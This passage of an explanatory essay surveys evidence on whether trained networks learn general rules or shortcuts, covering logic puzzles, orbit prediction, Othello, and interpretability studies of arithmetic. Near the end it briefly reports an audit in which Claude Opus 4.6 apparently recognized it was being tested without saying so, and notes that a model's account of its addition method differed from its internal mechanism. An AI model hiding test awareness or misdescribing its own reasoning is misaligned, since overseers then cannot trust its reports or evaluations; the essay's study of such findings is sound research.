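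The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Tossing a coin would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
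| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

A network that had learned forward chaining would solve the puzzles equally well however they were sampled. BERT did very well on puzzles sampled the same way as its training data, but fell close to chance on the hardest puzzles sampled another way. Training on both samples didn't fix this, because a slight change to the sampling method that picks the answers first lowered accuracy again.

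Zhang and colleagues traced part of the failure to a shortcut. Adding a rule to a puzzle can never make a provable conclusion unprovable, so the more rules a puzzle has, the more likely the answer is to be yes. In the rules-first sample, the answer is yes for 49.9% of the puzzles with 38 rules and for 92.7% of those with 80. A network can therefore lower its loss by using the number of rules, without following any of them. The strength of this correlation varies with the sampling method, so relying on it can help on one sample and cause errors on another.

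To find out whether BERT relied on the number of rules to predict the answer, the researchers built a version of the rules-first sample in which yes and no were equally common at each number of rules up to 80. On six-step puzzles, the original network's accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 88.3% on this balanced sample. A network trained on the balanced sample scored 68.1% on the answers-first puzzles, compared with 57.3% for the original network. So BERT had been using the number of rules as a shortcut. Removing that shortcut from the training data helped, but the network still had other shortcuts to rely on.

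Removing all the useful statistics from the puzzles looks hopeless. Among the rules-first puzzles with 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, the answer is yes 99.1% of the time. In a balanced sample, half the answers must be no, but only 0.9% of these puzzles have that answer, so one would have to generate about 56 times as many puzzles as the sample needs (0.5/0.009). Other combinations could be worse, and some useful statistics may be too complicated for anyone to think of.

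Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason. It hasn't learned the full function, which would score 100% on every sample. But the network trained on rules-first puzzles still answered 99.3% of two-step puzzles and 96.0% of three-step puzzles correctly on the other sample, so it may have learned a sound method for short proofs and guessed at longer ones. BERT also had to answer in a single pass. Even so, the result strongly supports the critics, because weights that compute the full function existed and the examples could have covered every case, yet training found a method that worked reliably only on familiar samples.

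### Newer models and written steps

In *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, Roy, M and colleagues (2025) gave newer models SimpleLogic-type puzzles of up to 11 steps. In a second set, they replaced the adjectives with random strings such as "a#d}" so that familiar words could not provide clues. GPT-5 solved 100% of both sets. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 93% of the ordinary puzzles and 65% of those with random strings, while GPT-4.1 solved about 65% of both. A version of BERT they had trained on 40,000 puzzles of up to seven steps solved 71% of the ordinary puzzles and 61% of those with random strings.

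Roy and colleagues conclude that small networks like BERT are cheaper for this kind of task, since GPT-5 needed about 90 hours to get through a test set. But GPT-5's perfect scores matter more for the dispute about what training can find. Zhang and colleagues point out that statistical features almost never determine the answer completely, so a network that relied on them should make at least a few mistakes in 3,600 puzzles. The drop in Claude's score is harder to interpret, because the model may have relied on meaningful words or had trouble reading strings that its tokeniser splits in odd ways.

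GPT-5 writes out reasoning before it answers, and an experiment with small transformers suggests why this might matter. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) studies a transformer that writes intermediate steps but is rewarded only for its final answer. In one experiment, every training example needed at most four steps, and the trained network also solved problems that needed as many as eleven. The condition on data in the title concerns the share of training examples that need few steps. A network that has learned to take one step correctly can repeat it, whereas BERT had to complete the whole proof within its layers.

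Written reasoning does not eliminate shortcuts. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, altered well-known puzzles to make the answers trivial. The reasoning models of mid-2025 often failed on these, even when they could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently. The researchers list statistical shortcuts, errors in intermediate steps and difficulty with long texts among the causes.

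### Nineteen tasks and seven theories

A single family of puzzles might be unusual, but *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) covers 19 tasks. It compares the results of training transformers on these tasks with seven theories about what transformers can do in a single pass. Four of the theories are the circuit classes AC⁰ and TC⁰, the counting language C-RASP and the theory of sensitivity, and the other three draw on formal languages, on clusters of computers that exchange messages, and on how much information has to pass from the beginning of an input to the rest. Only the theory of sensitivity is about what training finds, while the rest are about what a transformer can represent or how much information it can move.

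For each theory, the researchers worked out which tasks it implies are easy and which are hard, proving new results where nobody had applied the theory before. They then ran three kinds of experiment:

- **Familiar lengths.** They trained a four-layer transformer on inputs of one length and tested it on new inputs of the same length, up to 256 symbols. They tried training sets of 256 to 65,536 examples, with five random starting points for each.
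- **Longer inputs.** They trained on inputs of up to 32 symbols and tested on up to 256, using 27 designs that combined three network sizes with nine ways of telling the network about positions.
- **Language models.** They gave five existing models a description of each task and three solved examples, with reasoning switched off.

A task counted as easy if the model scored at least 90% at the greatest length, on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, this means 95% of answers are right. Only one of the five starting points had to succeed, so "easy" means that training can find a solution, though perhaps only rarely. "Hard" means that training did not find one within a fixed budget.

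TC⁰ allows 17 of the 19 tasks, and its predictions match 10 of the 19 results at familiar lengths. Predicting that every task is hard would have matched 11. This comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers counted a task as "easy" whenever the theory didn't rule it out. C-RASP matched the most results, 16 of 19.

Across all seven theories, 34 of the 40 predictions of "hard" match the results at familiar lengths, compared with 47 of the 83 predictions of "easy". This difference is unsurprising, since a proof about capacity can rule out success but can't guarantee it.

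All the tasks in the next table are in TC⁰. "One lookup" means finding the previous occurrence of the current symbol and returning the symbol after it. "Two lookups" means repeating this once from the new position. In the edge task, the input lists the connections in a network of points, and the question is whether a particular connection is on the list.

| Task | Familiar lengths | Trained to 32, tested to 256 | Language models without reasoning |
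|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Solved | Solved | Not solved |
| Parity | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| One lookup | Solved | Solved | Not solved |
| Two lookups | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| Edge on the list | Not solved | Not solved | Solved |
| One type of bracket, nested at most four deep | Solved | Not solved | Not solved |
| One type of bracket, any depth | Not solved | Solved | Not solved |
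| Binary addition | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

Majority is the clearest success. A network trained on strings of at most 32 bits could tell whether most of the bits in a 256-bit string were 1s. It can't have done this by memorizing strings, so it must have learned something like a general way of comparing the two counts, which is functional structure by the test of extrapolation.

The network failed to learn parity even on strings of eight bits. With the largest training set, its accuracy on the training examples themselves was between 49.7% and 59.1%. Only 256 eight-bit strings exist, so it could have scored perfectly by memorizing a table of 256 entries, but it learned neither the table nor the rule. Several of the theories correctly predicted that parity would be hard, but the predictions rested on the claim that transformers can't represent it for inputs of every length,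 which doesn't matter with eight bits. Altabaa and colleagues think the theory of sensitivity comes closest to the real cause, because it attributes the difficulty to finding the right weights in training.

The edge task should be simple, since it only requires checking whether one item is on a list. The small transformers failed when the only feedback was whether the final answer was right. They succeeded when the researchers also labelled each connection in the list according to whether it was the one in the question, and moved the question to the beginning so that the network could use it while processing the list. The added feedback may therefore not explain the whole improvement, but the same kind of network failed or succeeded depending on how the researchers presented and labelled the examples. The language models managed the task with the question at the end.

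The bracket results differ because the researchers tried only one design at familiar lengths but 27 on longer inputs. The single design failed when brackets could be nested to any depth. Of 135 training runs with the 27 designs, one learned to handle brackets of any depth at all lengths up to 256. That network's only information about position was a marker at the start, which may have favoured counting the brackets. Other tasks needed other ways of representing positions, and none worked for every task. A critic who had looked at only one design could have reported that transformers do not learn the bracket rule.

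With reasoning switched off, large language models failed on long inputs at majority, which a tiny transformer can learn in about a thousand training steps. When GPT-5 was free to reason, it solved most of the tasks up to the greatest length tested, 128. The exceptions were brackets, binary addition and one task that required looking up three positions. The researchers attributed the bracket failures mainly to the answer format, which required listing all the legal next symbols after every bracket. Since reasoning doesn't change the weights, whether GPT-5 "has learned" majority depends on whether it has to answer in a single pass.

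### Predicting orbits without gravity

The tasks so far have right or wrong answers. It is harder to tell whether a network that predicts well has learned the mechanism behind the data. The astronomer Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which made accurate predictions possible. Newton later explained the orbits by gravity, which also explains much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that has learned to predict orbits has only a description like Kepler's or has also learned Newton's explanation.

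In one experiment, researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. Its average squared error over a single step was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

To test for a mechanism they devised an "inductive bias probe", which examines the guesses a network makes after seeing only a few examples. It works as follows:

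1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns a state to every input. For an orbit, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small sets of examples in which the output depends only on the state, in a different way each time. For orbits there were 100 sets of 100 examples.
3. Train a separate copy of the network briefly on each set.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs.
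5. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar outputs from copy after copy, and whether inputs with different states get different ones.
6. Compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state directly.

A simpler test involves a walker on a line of five squares who starts on square 1 and moves right, moves left or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right" both end on square 2. The test labels each square 0 or 1 at random and trains a copy of the network on some walks and their labels. If the network represents each walk by its final square, it should give those two walks the same label, whatever that label is. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer scored 0.48 for treating walks to the same square alike and 0.68 for telling different squares apart. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. Yet the next move that each network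 ranked most likely was always legal.

The orbit transformer did poorly on the probe, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The true formula, Newton's law, is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The program found a different formula, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five formulas did not include the distance. When the researchers gave the true state to a simple learner, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

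The oracle arguably had an unfair advantage because it received each simulated planet's mass, which the transformer could hardly have worked out from the positions. Each planet has at most a five-hundredth of its sun's mass, so its own mass barely affects its path. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the further training, from which a network that knew how force varies with distance could work out the rest. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass. The formula for those pairs was F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which does get weaker with distance but is still wrong.

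The probe measures what a network readily builds on when it learns something new, which is a stricter test than checking whether the network contains the relevant information. The researchers also trained transformers on the board game Othello, where the state is the position on the board. On the probe, training on games did not help a transformer treat move sequences alike when they led to the same board, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart. But when the researchers trained it further to identify which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that had not been trained on games, so it had evidently learned something useful about the board. When the researchers had a network reconstruct boards, many of its mistakes did not change the set of legal moves, which is what a network needs to predict the next move.

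They also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model was given 450 positions of a planet and the true force values for ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. It wasn't told that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. The models can presumably state Newton's law, but they may not have recognised that it applied to the unlabelled numbers. The test covered only five solar systems, so it is weak evidence.

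### Kepler or Newton

A few months later, in *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked why the orbit transformer had not learned the force law. They first looked at how it represented space. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. At the start of training, neighbouring bins had no more in common than distant ones, so the network had to learn which bins were close together, and it learned this only roughly. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed a circular orbit from the network's representations, they got four blurred clouds of points. A network that represents distances inaccurately will struggle to find a law that depends on them.

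They therefore gave a new transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet crashed into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network much more robust, and it then predicted better than networks that used bins. But it still did not represent the force precisely internally.

What made the difference was how many past positions the network could see. In Newtonian mechanics two are enough. If Δt is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

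2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (Δt)² × (acceleration),

where the acceleration points towards the sun and has size GM/r², with GM measuring the strength of the sun's pull. Suppose that GM is 1 and Δt is 0.2, and that a planet circling at distance 1 has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull takes 0.04 off the first coordinate, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

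Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different context lengths and tested how accurately a linear formula could recover various quantities from their internal activity, as measured by R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. With a context of two positions, R² was about 0.999 for the force but only about 0.9 for the size and shape of the ellipse. With a context of 100 positions, it was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network given the whole history had apparently learned to fit an ellipse and continue along it.

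The two-position result is less surprising than it sounds, because rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as the next position, minus twice the current one, plus the previous one, all divided by (Δt)². A network that predicts accurately from two positions must therefore contain something very close to the force. The setting was also easier than the earlier one because each system had one planet and GM was always 1, so the network had no masses to learn. The researchers did not test whether the network could use the force in a new task, as the inductive bias probe would have done.

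Both solutions count as functional if the test is whether a rule works on new orbits, but a test about causes would distinguish them. Suppose that a passing object knocks the planet off course. Two observations later, a network that works from the force has enough information to predict the new path correctly, while a network that fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions is still using mostly points from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues did not run this test, though they speculate that only the Newtonian solution would cope with situations very unlike the training data.

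The long-context transformer could have represented the Newtonian solution by ignoring everything except the last two positions. Training didn't favor that solution, because fitting an ellipse is less sensitive to noise and gave lower prediction errors on the task the researchers had set. The network learned the force when they reduced its capacity until it could no longer fit an ellipse.

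## What has been found inside trained networks

Liu and colleagues looked for the mechanism itself, instead of inferring it from predictions, when they recovered the force on a planet from a transformer's internal activity. If such inspection is reliable, it could settle cases that predictions leave open, such as EXAM's rule-like extrapolation from stored pairs.

### Probes, interventions and circuits

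Researchers can record every activation in a network as it runs, but it is hard to work out what those numbers mean.

The weakest method is a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict some variable from the model's activations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Meta's language model Llama3-8B as it completed problems such as "226 − 68 =". Each probe used the activations from one layer and one position to pick the answer from 1,000 numbers. The probes were accurate only at the equals sign, and only from about the sixteenth of the 32 layers onward. This shows where the answer becomes available, but not how the model calculated it.

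A probe also can't show whether the model uses the information. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, x and y, and every later layer multiplies y by zero. A probe can read y perfectly, even though changing y has no effect on the output. Even a network with random weights preserves a lot of information about its input in scrambled form, which a probe can learn to unscramble.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes and several other popular methods produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues compare this to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the huge number of comparisons found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in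 the pictures. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against explicit alternatives. For a probe, the obvious alternative is that an untrained network would give the same result.

In an intervention, researchers change some activations and record what happens to the output. Ablation replaces an activation with zero or its average value, while patching replaces it with the value from a different input. Nikankin and colleagues ran Llama3-8B on problems such as "21 + 17 =" and copied the activations of one component at a time into its run on "226 − 68 =". If the answer then shifts from 158 towards 38, the model was using something in that component. A probe can't establish this. But the result doesn't show what the component calculates, and it can mislead, because the edit may produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, or other components may make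 up for the missing one. Méloux and colleagues also list causal methods among those that can produce explanations of random networks.

The most demanding method is to reverse-engineer a circuit, the set of components that perform a task. Researchers write down the algorithm they think the circuit uses, say which component carries out each step, and replace the components with the formulas they are supposed to compute. If the network still performs the task, the explanation is good enough for the inputs tested. Another algorithm might give the same results on those inputs, but passing the test is still evidence for the explanation, because a detailed explanation could have failed in many places.

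### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 40 + 90 gives 17 rather than 130. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this addition on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,800. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 40 comes after 39.

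The network soon got all the training pairs right by memorising them, but its accuracy on the other 8,900 or so pairs stayed low. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then recovered the algorithm from the weights. The network places every number on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a lies k × a/113 turns from the start. This network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, the position of 40 is 560/113 = 4.956 turns, the same place as 0.956, and the position of 90 is 0.150. Adding the two gives 1.106 turns, the same place as 0.106, which is the position of 17.

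The network represents these positions as sines and cosines, so it can add angles with the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the corresponding identity for sin(x + y). It then gives each candidate answer c a score made up of one term per frequency k, cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is 17.

The table shows the scores of four candidate answers to 40 + 90 if all five frequencies have equal weight. In the network, the frequencies' weights differ somewhat.

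| Frequency | 17 | 18 | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.998 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Total | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, 17 and 25 get almost the same score. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and 1, which both score 2.59. A lookup table would need 12,769 entries, while this method needs ten numbers for each of the 113 inputs (a sine and a cosine at each frequency) and one rule for combining them.

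The ablations support this explanation well. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output greatly increased the loss, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest had slightly hindered the network. The researchers also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3% and didn't affect accuracy. When they removed only the ten directions in the neurons' activity that carry the sines and cosines the network uses, the loss rose to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

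The network's representations of the input numbers contained a sixth frequency, but the later parts of the network made little use of it. A probe could presumably have read this mostly unused information easily.

Because the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network did not depend on these frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it depended on them more and more, although its accuracy on unseen pairs hardly changed. That accuracy improved suddenly afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers. Someone who tested the network after 5,000 passes would have seen only memorisation, even though the general method was already forming.

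The cause seems to be weight decay, which constantly shrinks the network's weights during training. The circles fit the data with smaller weights than memorisation does, and without weight decay or something similar the network never generalised. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory of two competing circuits. Their theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data.

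This network is a counterexample to the claim that gradient descent finds only associative solutions, and the counterexample doesn't rely on any theorem about capacity. But the rule works only for numbers the network saw in training, and each of those appeared in about 34 training pairs as the first number and about 34 as the second. A new, 114th symbol would have no learned place on the circles, which is the problem Marcus described.

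### A board inside an Othello network

In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from legal games without giving it the rules or showing it a board (*Emergent world representations*, 2022). The model learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly.

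Their probes could read from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a transformer with random weights. The researchers then edited the activations so that the probes read a board with one disc changed. The network's predictions changed to fit the new board, even when no legal game could have produced it. The edits reduced the average number of errors, measured against the legal moves on the edited board, from about 2.6 to about 0.1, so the network was using the board it represented.

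The probes in that study were small non-linear networks, and simpler linear ones did much worse. Nanda later found that linear probes work well if they are trained to detect "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. If a probe fails, the researcher may have looked for the variable in the wrong form.

In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), jylin and colleagues found many neurons in the network that follow local rules for working out the board. One rule is roughly that if someone has just played on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to the player who moved. Rules like this are unreliable individually, but the network combines a great many of them.

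The two findings are compatible, because one is about what the network represents and the other is about how it computes that representation. The board appears nowhere in the training data, and editing the network's representation of it changes the predictions, so that representation is more than a record of which moves tend to follow which. But the network doesn't seem to compute it with one general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics could be enough to predict legal moves reliably in a board game, whereas no heuristic is likely to cover every possible sum.

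### How language models add

Nikankin and colleagues studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, perform the four basic arithmetic operations. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads (units that each move information between positions) carry the numbers and the operation to the equals sign. The neurons in the layers between the attention layers then produce the answer. When the researchers fixed everything outside this circuit at its average value, the circuit still accounted for 96% of the model's performance. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of them, were enough.

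Many of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. For 226 − 68, the range contains 31 possible answers. Adding a neuron for answers ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178, and adding one for answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 would leave only 158.

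The researchers listed the types of pattern they had noticed and used a program to match neurons to them. The program classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, counting an overlap above 60% as a match. Switching off all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. For Pythia, they chose neurons according to the patterns each problem fitted, and switching off 25 of these per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

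Pythia also showed no sign of grokking. The heuristics were already its main mechanism at the earliest checkpoint where it did arithmetic well, and they accumulated gradually after that. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

A few months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came close to the opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. All three models represent numbers on what the paper calls a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position on the circle of period 10 gives its last digit. For 36 + 59, moving 6 steps and then 9 around that circle leads to 5, the last digit of the sum, and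 moving 36 steps and then 59 around the circle of period 100 leads to 95.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers patched activations from one sum into another and measured how much this raised the score of the first sum's answer. Patching in the real activations raised the score by 8.34. A helix described by only nine numbers raised it by 7.21, a general statistical summary of the same size by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. As a control, the researchers fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and this helix had no causal effect.

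In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the helices for the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. However, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the addition step, in which the two helices become one. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities like those in the modular network. They also allow that this "Clock" method may be one of several that the models use at once. Even small transformers trained on modular addition sometimes learn a different algorithm, called "Pizza".

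In 2025, Anthropic traced the same kind of sum in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes two parallel paths for computing 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the sum, while the other contains a component for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, which gives a last digit of 5. Together they produce 95. The same component was active in quite different text, such as a citation where the model had to predict the year from a journal's volume number. When asked how it had found the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as taught in school.

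These accounts may differ less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 as a heuristic. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the same neuron would be responding to one point on the circle of period 10. Both groups studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they were probably describing much of the same machinery. They disagree about how much organisation underlies the heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues accept that periodic features play a part but argue that the models also use many others. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results also suggest that the helix has limits, since it explained less than the general statistical summary did on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation.

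### Tracking a changing state

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), Li, Guo and Andreas trained language models to track a set of objects through a series of rearrangements. Theorists had predicted parallel shortcuts for this task. The models consistently learned one of two mechanisms.

The first method combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so sixty-four rearrangements need only six rounds. The second method starts with a heuristic, which uses whether the total number of swaps is odd or even to rule out half of the possible orders. With three objects, for instance, this leaves three of the six orders. The second method then combines rearrangements as the first does to determine which of the remaining orders is correct.

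One mechanism was much more robust than the other, and the researchers could steer a model towards either by first training it on another task. The heuristic amounts to solving the odd-or-even problem, which small transformers failed to learn in Altabaa and colleagues' experiments, so what a model learns evidently depends heavily on the training set-up.

### When heuristics amount to a function

Enough heuristics can add up to an exact method. If one component always gets the last digit of a sum right and another always gives a range of ten consecutive numbers that contains the sum, the two together determine every answer. For 36 + 59, the only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95. The method taught in schools also relies on memory, since children memorize a table of 100 single-digit sums. It is a general algorithm because the same table works in every column, for numbers of any length.

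Whether a network has learned functional structure depends less on whether it contains memorised pieces than on whether it reuses them, whether they cover all cases, and whether they still work on new kinds of input. The component for 6 and 9 in Claude is an example of reuse. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) studies reuse more systematically by comparing the neurons that a model needs for the same calculation written in symbols, in words and in code. It also cites Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that models first form an abstract representation of the operation in a word problem and then carry it out. That representation stays the same when the wording changes.

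A model's mistakes are also informative. GPT-J got almost a fifth of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums wrong, which a clean implementation of the clock algorithm would not do. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The model seems to have heuristics that cover these problems but don't always support the correct answer strongly enough. However, a noisy version of a general algorithm might fail in much the same way.

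Researchers can also state rival explanations in advance and check which best predicts the model's behaviour. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) does this for comparisons of quantities. Suppose a model is asked whether 900 metres is longer than 2 kilometres. Comparing only the numbers gives yes, whereas comparing only the units or converting exactly gives no. Researchers can distinguish the explanations by asking many such questions and intervening on the model's activations. The results favour heuristics, but the paper notes that its methods don't rule out exact computation and that one model may contain both.

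On this evidence, critics are partly right about addition in language models of this generation, since nobody has found a single general procedure for it. But a table of remembered sums describes these models even less well, because they break numbers into parts and combine those parts in the same ways across thousands of sums. These studies didn't test long numbers, only numbers that the model reads as a single token. Nikankin and colleagues think a model that reads one digit at a time might work differently. The models also had to answer in a single pass, whereas current ones can write out their working column by column.

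### How much of a model anyone can explain

The modular network has one layer and one task, and explaining it still took a lot of manual work. Ideally, researchers could read the weights of a large model as they would read a program. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes two obstacles to this. A neuron may contribute to several unrelated features depending on the context. And because a model represents many features in a limited space, some pairs of features have strong connections that do nothing useful or even do harm. If two such features are never active together in real text, someone reading the weights would infer a mechanism that the model never uses.

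Some recent results make neurons look easier to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which seems baffling if you look only at the inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

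Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from the same company, Goodfire, reports that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. The post replies that the choice of prompts matters, since one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what models do in unexpected situations. This is a serious point here because associative and functional solutions behave differently on unusual inputs. Understanding neurons individually may not be enough either, since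 most of the neurons important for arithmetic were easy to describe, but researchers still disagree about the method they carry out together.

Another approach is to translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions. Like a probe, this method reveals what information is present, and researchers need other methods to confirm that the model uses it.

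Two leading research groups have scaled back their goals for interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was moving from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on safety. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully. Fully explaining a model has proven difficult. Translating activations into text works well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, but not well enough to rely on them as a main safeguard. Lindsey adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers have more to explain by inspecting its internals. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the larger goal, arguing that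 researchers keep finding simpler circuits that match what networks actually do.

Researchers cannot yet check every mechanism in a trained model, so they cannot yet show that it has learned only correlations. To show that it has learned some functional structure, they need to find only one mechanism and test it well.

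## What the behaviour of current models shows

Nobody has reverse-engineered how the most capable current models prove theorems. The evidence about these models comes mostly from what they write, so it matters which outputs critics should accept as showing that a model has learned more than correlations.

### What would count as a demonstration

The model has to give correct answers to problems whose answers were not in its training data, because otherwise it could be recalling them. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the safest choice is a problem nobody had solved.

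The answer also needs an independent check. For a proof, the checker can be a group of mathematicians or a proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended one, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof.

The model should also still succeed when irrelevant details change, such as the names in a story. This test matters most when answers are short. Many competition problems ask for a single whole number, which a model can get right through a shortcut that fails on another version of the problem. A proof of many pages is much harder to get right by luck, because one wrong step can ruin it.

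### Three open problems

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. A rescaled grid gives slightly more, n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

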